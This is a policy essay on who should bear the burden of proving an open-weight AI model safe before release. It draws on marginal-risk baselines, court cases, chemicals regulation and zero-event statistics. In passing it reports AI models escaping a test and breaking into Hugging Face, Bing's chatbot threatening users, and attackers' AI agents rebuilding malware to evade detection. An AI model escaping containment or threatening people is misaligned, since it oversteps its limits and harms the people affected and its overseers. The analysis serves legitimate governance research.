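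People may disagree about the result even with good figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on the decision-makers' tolerance for risk. A developer can supply evidence about benefits and harms but has no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

### When small increases add up

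Marginal risk has a serious weakness if the baseline moves with each release. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious AI-assisted cyberattacks a year, and a regulator allows any release that raises the current number by no more than 5%. Eight developers each publish three models in a year, and every model adds the full 5%. The first model brings the annual number to 105. The twenty-fourth brings it to about 322, more than triple the original number, without the regulator ever having considered whether to allow an increase that large.

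Companies can also reduce the marginal risk of each step by moving at the same pace in smaller steps, as the AI researcher David Scott Krueger points out in his blog post *marginal risk is bs*. Under the 5% rule, a regulator would refuse a model that raised attacks by 15% but approve three successive versions that each raised them by 4.8% and led to the same total. Krueger acknowledges that adding up separate developers' risks can overstate the total when any one of several models could cause the same catastrophe. That affects how to estimate each increase, but a moving baseline still hides the total even if every estimate is right.

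One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which they used. With a fixed baseline of 100 attacks, the regulator would see the rise to 322. But it could not keep the 5% allowance, because the second release would take the total above 110.

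The regulator therefore also needs a cumulative cap. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly says that companies or regulators must settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before they assess marginal risk. If the cap were 200 attacks, the first 14 releases would pass and the fifteenth would fail. The developer of the fifteenth could complain that its model added only ten attacks, fewer than some later models would have added under the old rule. A cap also favors whoever releases first, and developers outside the regulator's reach can use it up.

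The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises a related objection that fixed standards could handicap developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Refusing the fifteenth model might do little good if attackers could simply use one of the other fourteen. A developer should therefore report both the increase over what is available today, which shows what refusing this model would achieve, and the total increase since a fixed date, which shows whether the overall situation is still tolerable. When the total approaches the cap, the government can tighten the conditions for new releases and strengthen other defences. It has to do so early because it cannot withdraw models already released.

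The cap can change even if the baseline is fixed. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold, and note that the same model may be acceptable in a society with strong defences but not in one without them. If better security software halved the number of attacks, there would be room for more releases.

### Using another developer's untested model as the baseline

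Developers already compare their models with competitors' models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed it to relax safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm this rigorously, conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

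A competitor's model is part of what attackers have even if the competitor never tested it, but without testing, nobody yet knows how much it can help them. Public benchmark scores may exaggerate the model's abilities, and an overrated baseline makes the next model's added risk look smaller than it is. If the competitor's model is open, the developer seeking permission can download and test it. Testing a closed model is much harder because its safeguards are partly hidden.

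The tests should treat a new model and the models it is compared with alike. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) states that the company fine-tuned only gpt-oss toward harm. If fine-tuning would have made the other models more dangerous, this was a cautious choice, because it made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. Comparing a new model as shipped with a fine-tuned competitor would make the new model look safer than it is.

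Equal scores are still not enough to show that releasing Heron would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Williams and colleagues list conditions under which adding an equally capable model would not change that risk: attackers know about the existing model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. Heron could fail the second condition if it ran on one desktop computer while the existing model needed a rack of servers. In that case Heron would bring the same ability to many more people.

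Williams and colleagues warn that the least careful company can end up setting the standard for everyone. Under Meta's 2025 framework, since replaced, for example, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies published equally dangerous models, each could say that the attack would have happened anyway, and neither model would reach the threshold.

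Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the operators liable. Krueger similarly argues that one laboratory's carelessness with dangerous viruses doesn't excuse another's. This analogy is weaker for open models, because a second laboratory adds another chance of an accident, whereas a second identical model may give an attacker nothing new. But it is still a good reason not to let developers cite one another's releases indefinitely to justify their own.

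Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. If the next developer could cite those models as a baseline without testing them, successive releases of more capable models would rest on weaker evidence. The EU code's "similarly safe" provision partly avoids this problem by requiring the reference model to have been through the full process. A law could let an applicant use an untested open model as a baseline if the applicant first tested it alongside its own model, for the same harm and with the same modifications, but the cumulative cap should still apply.

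### Which harms the claim should cover

The claim should cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, sexual imagery and fraud separately where the model could contribute to them, because a model that adds little risk in one area may add a lot in another. Heron produces only text, so its developer would have little to prove about sexual images, but it would need evidence about fraud beyond a passed biology test. NTIA recommended a similar separation, with indicators, thresholds and possible responses for each risk, including unlikely ones. A law limited to catastrophes would miss many of these harms. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, counts only very large single incidents, so it excludes most fraud and abusive imagery, however many victims they have in total.

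A decade without a catastrophe would do little to show that publishing a model had been the right decision. Even if publication created a 1% chance each year of a deliberate epidemic, there would be about a 90% chance of ten years without one. The developer therefore has to rely on tests of dangerous ability, on "uplift studies" that compare what people can do with and without the model, and on analysis of the steps that would still stop an attacker. Access to information may not be the hardest step. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models did not give significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. The troubleshooting test that OpenAI used in 2025 comes closer to measuring the practical help an attacker might lack.

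Frequent harms can be counted. If a country records 10,000 cases of a certain fraud each year, a 5% rise means 500 more cases, and police and banks can look for such a rise after a comparable model comes out. They would still have to separate the model's effect from other causes. The evidence should concern completed frauds and losses, because better scam emails may cause little harm if filters stop them, while a convincing cloned voice may bypass those filters altogether.

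Sexual imagery needs a different test from biology. Many open image models can already produce it after fine-tuning, and Kapoor and colleagues note that some run on a phone or laptop, so testing whether a new model can produce it would reveal little. A developer should instead measure how much easier the model makes it to create sexual images of a real person, and examine how many more people are likely to use it that way. The harm grows with each additional user and victim, so the existence of an equally capable model is a weaker justification for release than it would be if the concern were a single attacker, who needs only one model.

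Cyberattacks belong in both groups. Small intrusions happen constantly and investigators can count them, so a developer can use incident data from earlier releases. An attack that shuts down a power grid may have no close precedent, so the developer has to show what the model could do in a realistic test. It can't wait for an incident, because released weights can't be recalled.

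## Who must prove it, and how strongly

Suppose testers spend six months on Heron and still cannot say whether publishing its weights would enable serious misuse. Somebody has to decide anyway, and a law can settle in advance how. The phrase "burden of proof" loosely covers three separate rules:

- the burden of production: who has to bring evidence
- the burden of persuasion: who loses if the evidence does not settle the matter
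- the standard of proof: how convincing the evidence has to be

The outcome of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) depended on which side bore the burden of persuasion. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities challenged the education plan his school district had offered. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then put the burden on the side seeking relief, in this case the parents.

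The Court expected such ties to be rare. With a new AI model, a more common problem is that nobody has collected the evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that the side with the burden then loses. If nobody tests Heron, it stays on the API if its developer has the burden, but the developer is free to publish the weights if the government has it.

The usual American rule, that whoever seeks relief must prove the case, does not settle who should bear the burden here. The developer seeks relief under a law that requires a license to publish, but the regulator seeks it under a law that lets the regulator forbid publication. Legislators who choose between these designs may therefore assign the burden without noticing. They should assign it openly, because an agency may be unable to correct the choice later. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich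 Collieries* (1994), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Labor Department rule under which people claiming benefits for black lung disease won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced.

### How much risk is too much

Let p be the probability that publishing a model's weights would enable serious misuse. Let B be the net benefit of publication if it does not, and H the net loss if it does, both compared with keeping the model hosted. On average, publication is worth (1 − p)B − pH. This is greater than zero when

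p < B / (B + H)

Suppose publishing Heron would bring a benefit of 5 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, measured in the same unit. Publishing is then worthwhile on average only if the probability that Heron is dangerous is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. An assessor who starts with an estimate of 10% and learns nothing more should keep Heron hosted, because publishing it would lose 5.5 units on average (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5).

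| What the law requires | Result for Heron at an unresolved 10% risk |
|---|---|
| The government must show that danger is more likely than not | Publication |
| The developer must show that safety is more likely than not | Publication |
| The developer must show safety by "clear and convincing" evidence | Probably publication |
| The developer must show that the risk is below 4.8% | Hosting only |
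| The government must show that the risk is above 4.8% | Hosting only, if the 10% estimate counts as evidence |

Moving the burden to the developer is not enough to keep Heron hosted, because at a 10% risk Heron is 90% likely to be safe. That easily meets the "more likely than not" standard and probably meets "clear and convincing", which has no official number but is often put at around 75% by lawyers. The government could block publication even if it bore the burden, provided it only had to show that the risk exceeded 4.8%. But a court might not accept an assessor's starting estimate as evidence, in which case the government would need test results.

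American courts will not apply a stricter standard of proof on their own. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the "more likely than not" standard applies in civil cases unless a statute, the Constitution or some unusual government coercion calls for more. It rejected the argument that an employer's control of the evidence justified a higher standard. The ordinary standard makes both sides share the risk of error about equally, which is fair when the two errors are about equally bad, but in Heron's case one error is 20 times as bad as the other.

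The threshold depends on the 5 and the 100, which are assumptions. If the loss were only 20, the threshold would be 20% and the developer could publish Heron. If it were 1,000, the threshold would be about 0.5%. The AI Frontiers essay against precaution argues that risk also depends on how much confidence the estimates deserve. But any standard of proof requires some assumption about how the loss compares with the benefit. Anyone who would allow publication unless danger is more likely than not is in effect assuming that the loss from a dangerous release is no larger than the benefit of a safe one. That is a much bolder assumption than 100 to 5 for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

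The formula also assumes that a refusal is permanent, but the developer of a hosted model can publish it later. Suppose a test reliably identifies a dangerous model but delays publication long enough to lose a tenth of the benefit. At a 10% risk, testing Heron and publishing it only if it passes is worth about 4.1 units on average. Even at a 3% risk, which is low enough to justify publication under the formula, testing first is worth about 4.4 units and publishing at once only about 1.9. Real tests miss things, so these figures overstate the value of testing. They still suggest that a law should often require testing even when a model's risk is probably below the threshold.

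### The case for the developer bearing the burden

*Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers should provide positive evidence that they understand their systems and keep the risks acceptable, and that a lack of clear evidence of danger is not enough. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise says developers should have to demonstrate safety, and suggests that this could encourage them to release models in phases.

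One reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it knows more about the model. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers have more information about their models, get it earlier, and would struggle to share some of their tacit knowledge even if the law required it. The parents in *Schaffer* made a similar argument about their school district. The U.S. Supreme Court called this their most plausible argument but rejected it because the law already gave parents access to the school's records and an independent evaluation at public expense. A government that could test Heron's weights before publication would also have much less of an information disadvantage. It may even know more than the developer about who might misuse the model.

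Access does not help, however, if the developer has avoided investigating the risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about putting product dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might find the documents. The paper also notes that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. If the government bears the burden of persuasion, a developer can improve its chance of being allowed to publish the weights by running fewer tests, whereas if the developer bears the burden, missing evidence counts against it. This incentive is a better reason to put the burden on developers than the fact that they know more about their models, because a disclosure rule could partly correct that imbalance.

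Another reason is that publication is irreversible. Even companies that favour openness accept this. Microsoft acknowledged it in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter of 24 July 2026 that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many other companies also signed.

Withholding a model can also do lasting harm. A hospital cannot go back and treat last year's patients with better software, and customers who adopt a foreign model may not switch back. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that closed models can concentrate significant risks if outsiders cannot see how people use them. These losses belong in the calculation, although a regulator can stop them from growing by reversing its decision. The argument from irreversibility weakens if the review drags on, because AI models age quickly and a two-year delay could amount to a refusal.

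The developer also gains from publication while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose Heron's developer would receive 2 of the 5 units of benefit and expects to bear 5 of the 100 units of loss. Publication is then worthwhile for the developer at any risk below 2/7, or about 29%. It would publish at a 10% risk, even though society would lose on average.

Liability could narrow that gap without requiring proof in advance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* favours making commercial distributors liable for foreseeable harm from inadequate safeguards, and notes that the EU's new product liability directive applies to open-weight models that companies supply commercially. But no developer could pay for the damage from an epidemic, and it is often unclear who would be liable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open who should be responsible when someone modifies a model to do harm. A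 commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), says there is no precedent on whether a company is negligent if its open-weight model later enables a large attack.

If proving safety is expensive, a company could also abandon a harmless model that hospitals need, because it may capture little of the benefit of giving the weights away. The law should therefore make developers pay to test for specific dangers, but not for an open-ended search for every possible danger.

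### The case for the government bearing the burden

Critics of putting the burden of proof on developers say nobody can prove a negative. Testers cannot test Heron against every prompt, set of training data or attacker, so a law that required proof that it could never cause harm would in effect ban it.

The decision rule requires less. Suppose testers train Heron toward harm and then measure what it can do, and suppose every safe model would pass this test. If the test catches more than 55% of dangerous models, a pass is enough to lower Heron's risk from 10% to below 4.8%. Showing that a test is that good may be difficult, but researchers can attempt it. The government could not meet a standard of certainty about the future either, because it cannot prove that an epidemic will happen. If the standard is impossible to meet, whichever side bears the burden of proof loses.

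The benefits of openness are a better argument. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems, even though anyone can scrutinise an open model. It cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which the company had to investigate with an open-weight model. OpenAI models that had escaped from a test carried out the break-in. Mishcon de Reya adds that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for that test, so keeping the weights closed did not prevent the escape or the break-in.

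Such benefits raise the acceptable level of risk. If publishing a safe Heron were worth 15 units instead of 5, the threshold would be about 13%, and the developer could publish with a 10% risk still unresolved. The developer should still have to show the benefits, because it can find out which hospitals want the weights and why the API does not suit them, and it has a strong incentive to tell the regulator.

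A large laboratory can afford the cost of proof more easily than a small open-source team can. For this reason, Mishcon de Reya supports exempting less capable models, but it warns that AI companies should not set the threshold alone. Such an exemption would protect most small developers, but not a small team that builds a very capable model. That team may need public help with testing.

Supporters of openness also argue that restrictions need strong evidence because they interfere with a generally useful technology. The AI Frontiers essay says people would not accept restrictions on speech, groceries or electricity without compelling evidence of harm. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because regulators inspect food and power equipment without first proving that a particular product has hurt someone. The essay itself compares testing and documentation for AI with practice in healthcare,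 transport and nuclear power.

The US government took a more moderate position in 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* said that confining a model to hosted access would impose substantial burdens and should require "significant evidence of risk". It advised the government to monitor first and intervene only if a risk crossed its threshold. Officials would test leading closed models to learn what open models could soon do. NTIA called the time open models take to catch up the "policymaking runway".

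This plan depends on the government acting quickly. NTIA acknowledged that restrictions work best before an open model has the dangerous ability, and that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, and the gap was expected to shrink. A government that starts gathering evidence when a new ability appears in a closed model may still be debating a rule when an open model with that ability comes out. NTIA's evidence requirement is reasonable only if the government can compel developers to provide evidence early, and NTIA did recommend compulsory audits where appropriate.

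Casper and colleagues argue that the power to compel evidence should not depend on already having strong evidence. In their view, a limited understanding of the risks can be a reason to postpone rules about what a developer may do with a system. But it is a reason to adopt rules about how the developer works, such as registration, risk assessment and incident reports, because these produce the missing information and are much less burdensome. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed, including the EU, China and the United States, fully required independent risk assessments.

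Casper and colleagues' argument strongly supports a burden of production, which requires Heron's developer to run and report tests, because this rule governs how the developer works. A burden of persuasion would also restrict what the developer may do, by forbidding publication if the tests were inconclusive, so it needs a separate justification. The serious harm from a mistaken publication can justify it for the most dangerous models, but not for every model.

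### The dispute of July 2026

The companies behind the July letter asked governments to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". If a harm counts as demonstrated only once it has happened, governments could not act until it was too late to recall the weights. The companies also support rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but they do not say whether a dangerous test result would count as a demonstrated harm.

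Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded within days. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders, arguing that in biology, attackers might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences could take years to develop. He wanted any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and said these tests should determine whether open models pose a greater risk.

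Anthropic sells closed models, so its critics suspect that it wants to burden its competitors. Many of the letter's signatories also have commercial reasons for their position, since they publish open models, host them or sell chips to run them. These interests don't make either side's argument wrong, but they are a reason to have someone else design the tests.

Amodei's proposal would give developers the burden of production, meaning they must supply the evidence, but does not specify whether a model can be released if the results are inconclusive. The AI Frontiers essay opposes precaution but comes close to this proposal. It accepts that governments could, if necessary, require developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with public institutes and document their decisions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of persuasion, or which side loses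 when the evidence is inconclusive. This matters only for a model like Heron, whose tests leave real doubt.

### How chemicals law handles missing evidence

Lawmakers have tried several answers to this problem for industrial chemicals. The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, follows the principle "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and larger quantities require more data. The EU's chemicals agency checks that each file is complete but examines only some in depth, and registration does not mean that a substance has been approved.

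REACH places a heavier burden on companies only for the most worrying substances. To keep using one on a special list, a company must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict a substance not on the list, the authorities must usually show that its risk is unacceptable.

The older American law, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, left more of the work to the government. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but it did not have to produce a minimum set of safety data. If the EPA took no action during the review period, normally 90 days, the company could start production. Before ordering tests, the EPA generally had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure to it was substantial, so it needed some evidence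 to demand more. Restricting a chemical already on the market was even harder. The EPA spent about ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, and a federal appeals court overturned most of it in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome adequate measure.

Since Congress reformed the law in 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding about each new chemical before production can start. If it lacks the information to judge the risk, it must restrict the chemical until it has enough. It can also order tests without first finding a risk. The company still does not have to prove safety as a drug maker does, but it can no longer proceed just because the EPA has not responded.

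If Heron were a chemical, its developer could have released it under the old American law after waiting 90 days. Under the 2016 version, the developer would have to wait for a regulator's finding. Under REACH, it could release Heron after filing its data, unless Heron belonged on the special list. So even a duty to provide data as strict as the EU's would not by itself stop a release with an unresolved 10% risk.

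The 2016 approach suits open weights best because it makes missing information a reason to wait. The case for waiting is stronger for weights than for chemicals, since a regulator can close a chemical plant but cannot stop people from copying a file. However, EPA reviews have often run well past 90 days since the reform, and with a similar delay, an AI model could be obsolete before anyone ruled on it.

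### If weights are speech

The First Amendment limits how American lawmakers can regulate weights in a way that it does not for chemicals, because it makes courts deeply suspicious of "prior restraint", which means stopping someone from publishing before a court has found the material unlawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the appeal of a man convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film.

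The Court reversed his conviction. It accepted that a state may require people to submit films in advance, but only under strict conditions. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. The censor must also either license the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and the court must decide promptly. Maryland's law met none of these conditions. In an earlier Maryland case, a distributor had waited four months for a first court ruling and six for a final ruling in its favor.

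If the same rules governed weights, Congress could make Heron's developer submit the model for testing but could not make the developer prove that it was safe. The government might also have to meet the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, which the Court has required in some First Amendment cases. A 10% chance of danger would fall far short of that standard.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed the kind of licence required to export weapons. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals panel held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once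 an application had gone to the president, and no court could review their final decision.

The panel treated source code as expression because programmers write it for other people to read and can use it to convey ideas. It contrasted source code with object code, the translated version that a computer runs.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts that the court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a district judge ended the case because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. Other appeals courts have since agreed that the First Amendment covers computer code. But in 2001 one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

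Weights resemble object code in that a computer runs them and nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. But researchers also study weights directly and publish them to share their results. A court could follow the DVD case and decide that publishing weights is partly expressive, while still letting the government regulate the model's dangerous abilities. The question is unsettled, so lawmakers should not assume they can put the burden of persuasion on the developer. However courts classify weights, a law is more likely to survive a challenge if it names specific dangers, sets a deadline and allows a quick appeal. The encryption rules had none of these features for the applications that mattered most.

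### Splitting the burden

Under *Freedman*, the exhibitor must hand over the film and the censor must prove the case against it. A similar law for weights would make the developer provide tests and the government justify any refusal. That would work well for most models, but if the government had to show that danger was more likely than not, the developer could still publish Heron at an unresolved 10% risk.

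The rule for the most dangerous models could instead be a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the law accepts until the other side disproves it. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes one for lawsuits over AI training data. Once a copyright owner made an initial showing, the developer would have to show where its data came from. Under the ordinary federal rule, a presumption shifts only the burden of production, which is the duty to offer evidence. The proposal would also shift the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the court, because the developer alone holds the records. The paper cites a patent law that does the same to manufacturers accused of secretly using a patented process.

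For open weights, the government could trigger the presumption by showing that a model has a specified dangerous ability once testers have fine-tuned it. Heron would trigger it because of what it can do after training on virology papers. The developer could then try to rebut the presumption by showing that the other open model is equally capable after the same training and as easy for attackers to use, so publishing Heron's weights would add little risk.

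If the presumption shifts only the burden of production, the developer can meet it with some plausible evidence about the other model, and the government must then persuade as before. If it shifts the burden of persuasion but the statute sets no standard of proof, the developer wins by showing that safety is more likely than not, which it can do even at a 10% risk. The statute therefore has to shift the burden of persuasion and set a maximum risk. That maximum need not be 4.8%, which depends on the assumed costs, but the statute should require much more confidence in safety when the possible harm is an epidemic than when it is a small rise in spam.

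Meta's July finding that Muse Spark 1.1 was at "high risk" without safeguards shows how such a trigger might work. Under this kind of law, the finding would have created a presumption against publishing version 1.1's weights, and a regulator could reasonably have extended that presumption to a close successor. Before releasing Muse Spark Open in October, Meta would then have had to show either that its extra training had removed the dangerous ability or that publishing the weights would add little risk.

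A developer might try to avoid the trigger by testing badly. The law could discourage this by prescribing the tests, having outsiders run them and treating a missing result as a failure. A crude test could also flag harmless models, so a developer should be able to challenge the trigger as well as the presumption that follows.

The law also needs a rule for when the regulator misses its deadline. If the model did not trigger the presumption, the developer should be free to publish the weights, as chemical makers were free to proceed under the old American chemicals law. If the model did trigger it, the model should stay on its API, but the developer should be able to go straight to court. A court might reject even this second rule if it held that weights are speech, because *Freedman* requires the government to start the case.

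## What a clean record in hosted use shows

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages in 2019: the 124-million-parameter version in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The company looked for misuse between releases. In August, it wrote that malicious use of the 774-million version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change its plan to release the largest one. Neither changed the plan, and when OpenAI published the 1.5-billion version in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing but had found no code, documentation or cases of misuse.

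OpenAI had published the weights of the smaller versions of GPT-2 instead of hosting them, so it had no telemetry. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes monitoring that relied on public forums and could not detect what skilled attackers were doing. Even public misuse would have been hard to recognise. OpenAI built a detector that identified the largest model's text about 95% of the time, and considered this too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of the 100,000 posts on a forum, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the posts that people wrote. It would flag about 95 of GPT-2's posts and about 5,000 human ones, so fewer than one in 50 flags would be correct.

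OpenAI learned more about the danger from outside researchers. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could generate propaganda for them. OpenAI therefore said in the same post that extremists could misuse GPT-2 and that it had no strong evidence of anyone doing so. These statements are compatible, but the Middlebury test was a better guide to what the weights made possible than the lack of strong evidence of misuse.

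Researchers at Cornell surveyed people on how credible they found GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the largest version. But it was comparing that version with a model it had published three months earlier, which is the moving baseline Krueger objects to.

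After nine months of releasing GPT-2 in stages, OpenAI could reasonably say that it had not seen crude, popular misuse of the smaller versions in the places it watched. But it did not know what capable groups were doing in private, and the public did not yet have the largest version. In a hosted stage, the developer can monitor private use and the public can use the largest version, although misuse that requires modified weights cannot occur.

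### How low a rate zero incidents can prove

Suppose Heron's developer served 100,000 accounts during the hosted year and found no misuse. The true rate of misuse could still be above zero, just as a surgeon who has never lost a patient may lose the next one. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues gave surgeons a simple rule for this situation, which they credit to Hanley. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, where n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. After 100 operations without a death, the death rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

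The 3 comes from a short calculation. If each case independently has a probability r of going wrong, the probability that all n go well is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20.

For Heron the limit is 3 in 100,000, provided the developer's monitoring catches all misuse. If it catches only a share d, it records misuse at the lower rate rd, and the limit on the true rate rises to 3/(nd).

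| Detection rate | Upper limit on misusing accounts per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |

A single account that helps a competent group make a pathogen could be a disaster, far worse than thirty accounts that send spam. The limit is also a rate, so the number of misusing accounts it allows grows with the service. At 3 in 100,000, a provider with 300 million accounts could have 9,000 that misuse the model.

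A regulator could easily mistake this upper limit for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare options can produce incoherent assessments, and that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. If a second model had only 1,000 accounts and no observed misuse, its limit would be 300 in 100,000, a hundred times Heron's. That difference comes entirely from the number of accounts, so it is no reason to think the second model is more dangerous.

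### Why accounts are not independent cases

The 3/n rule assumes that each case has the same chance of going wrong and does not affect the others. That is roughly true of a surgeon's patients, but users of an AI model learn from each other. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak, hundreds of accounts can use it within days, so eleven clean months may be weak evidence about the twelfth. Attackers also adapt to detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and kept rebuilding the malware until it was no longer detected.

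The number of accounts can also greatly exceed the number of people behind them. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers use automated registration and cycle through accounts to get around usage limits. If Heron's 100,000 accounts came in groups of 50 that behaved identically, the developer would have only 2,000 independent cases, and the limit would rise from 3 misusing accounts to 150, even with perfect detection. Counting prompts instead of accounts would overstate the evidence even more. Google saw one hacking group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws, and those prompts aren't separate tests of whether users are honest.

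Criminals can also use an honest customer's account. Anthropic found that attackers had stolen an AI API key during one intrusion and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the customer's identity would not have revealed this misuse.

The law could make the record less reliable. If it guaranteed that the weights would be published after a clean year, anyone planning serious misuse would have a reason to wait for them, because they could then use the model without being monitored. The most careful attackers would be the most likely to wait, and adding more ordinary users to the hosted stage would not reveal them.

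### From a rate of misuse to the risk of publication

To estimate the probability that publishing a hosted model's weights would enable serious misuse, an assessor needs more than the share of accounts that misuse it. The assessor also needs a starting estimate of that probability and a judgement of how likely the hosted stage was to reveal the danger.

Take the 10% starting estimate for Heron, and let s be the probability that a year of hosting would reveal the danger if Heron were dangerous. Assume for now that a safe model always has a clean record. By Bayes' theorem,

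risk after a clean record = 0.1(1 − s) / (0.1(1 − s) + 0.9)

If 100 of 1,000 models like Heron are dangerous and hosting exposes 20% of the dangerous ones, 80 dangerous models keep a clean record, alongside the 900 safe models. The risk that a model with a clean record is dangerous is then 80/980, or 8.2%. If hosting exposes 90% of the dangerous models, only 10 keep a clean record and the risk is 10/910, or 1.1%. Publication becomes worthwhile when the risk falls below 4.8%, so a clean record is enough in the second case but not in the first.

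Good monitoring alone does not make s high. Someone has to attempt the dangerous use during the year, the attempt has to get far enough past the safeguards to reveal what the model can do, and the provider has to recognise it. If these probabilities are 50%, 80% and 50%, s is 20%. Perfect monitoring would raise s only to 40%, and a clean record would still leave the risk at about 6%.

The more often people attempt a kind of misuse, the more likely the provider is to detect it at least once. Even if a provider detects only a tenth of attempts, it has a 90% chance of catching at least one out of 22, if they are independent. A clean record is therefore fairly good evidence against common misuse such as fraud, even with mediocre monitoring, but poor evidence against an attack that one group might try once.

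An assessor's conclusion also depends on their starting estimate. A clean record multiplies the odds of danger by 1 − s. If s is 20%, an assessor who started at 30% ends at about 26%, and one who started at 2% ends at 1.6%. They will still disagree about whether to publish the weights. They would do better to discuss the evidence behind their starting estimates than to wait for another clean year.

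*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions against trying to avoid the argument by starting from a neutral estimate, because different supposedly neutral estimates give conflicting advice when there are no events to count. From the same record, two common starting points put Heron's expected rate of misuse at about 1 and about 0.5 accounts per 100,000. The paper also warns that choosing a 95% limit to be cautious can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. It recommends using all the available information openly. For a regulator, that means basing the starting estimate on tests and on experience with similar models, and publishing the reasons.

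### What counts as misuse

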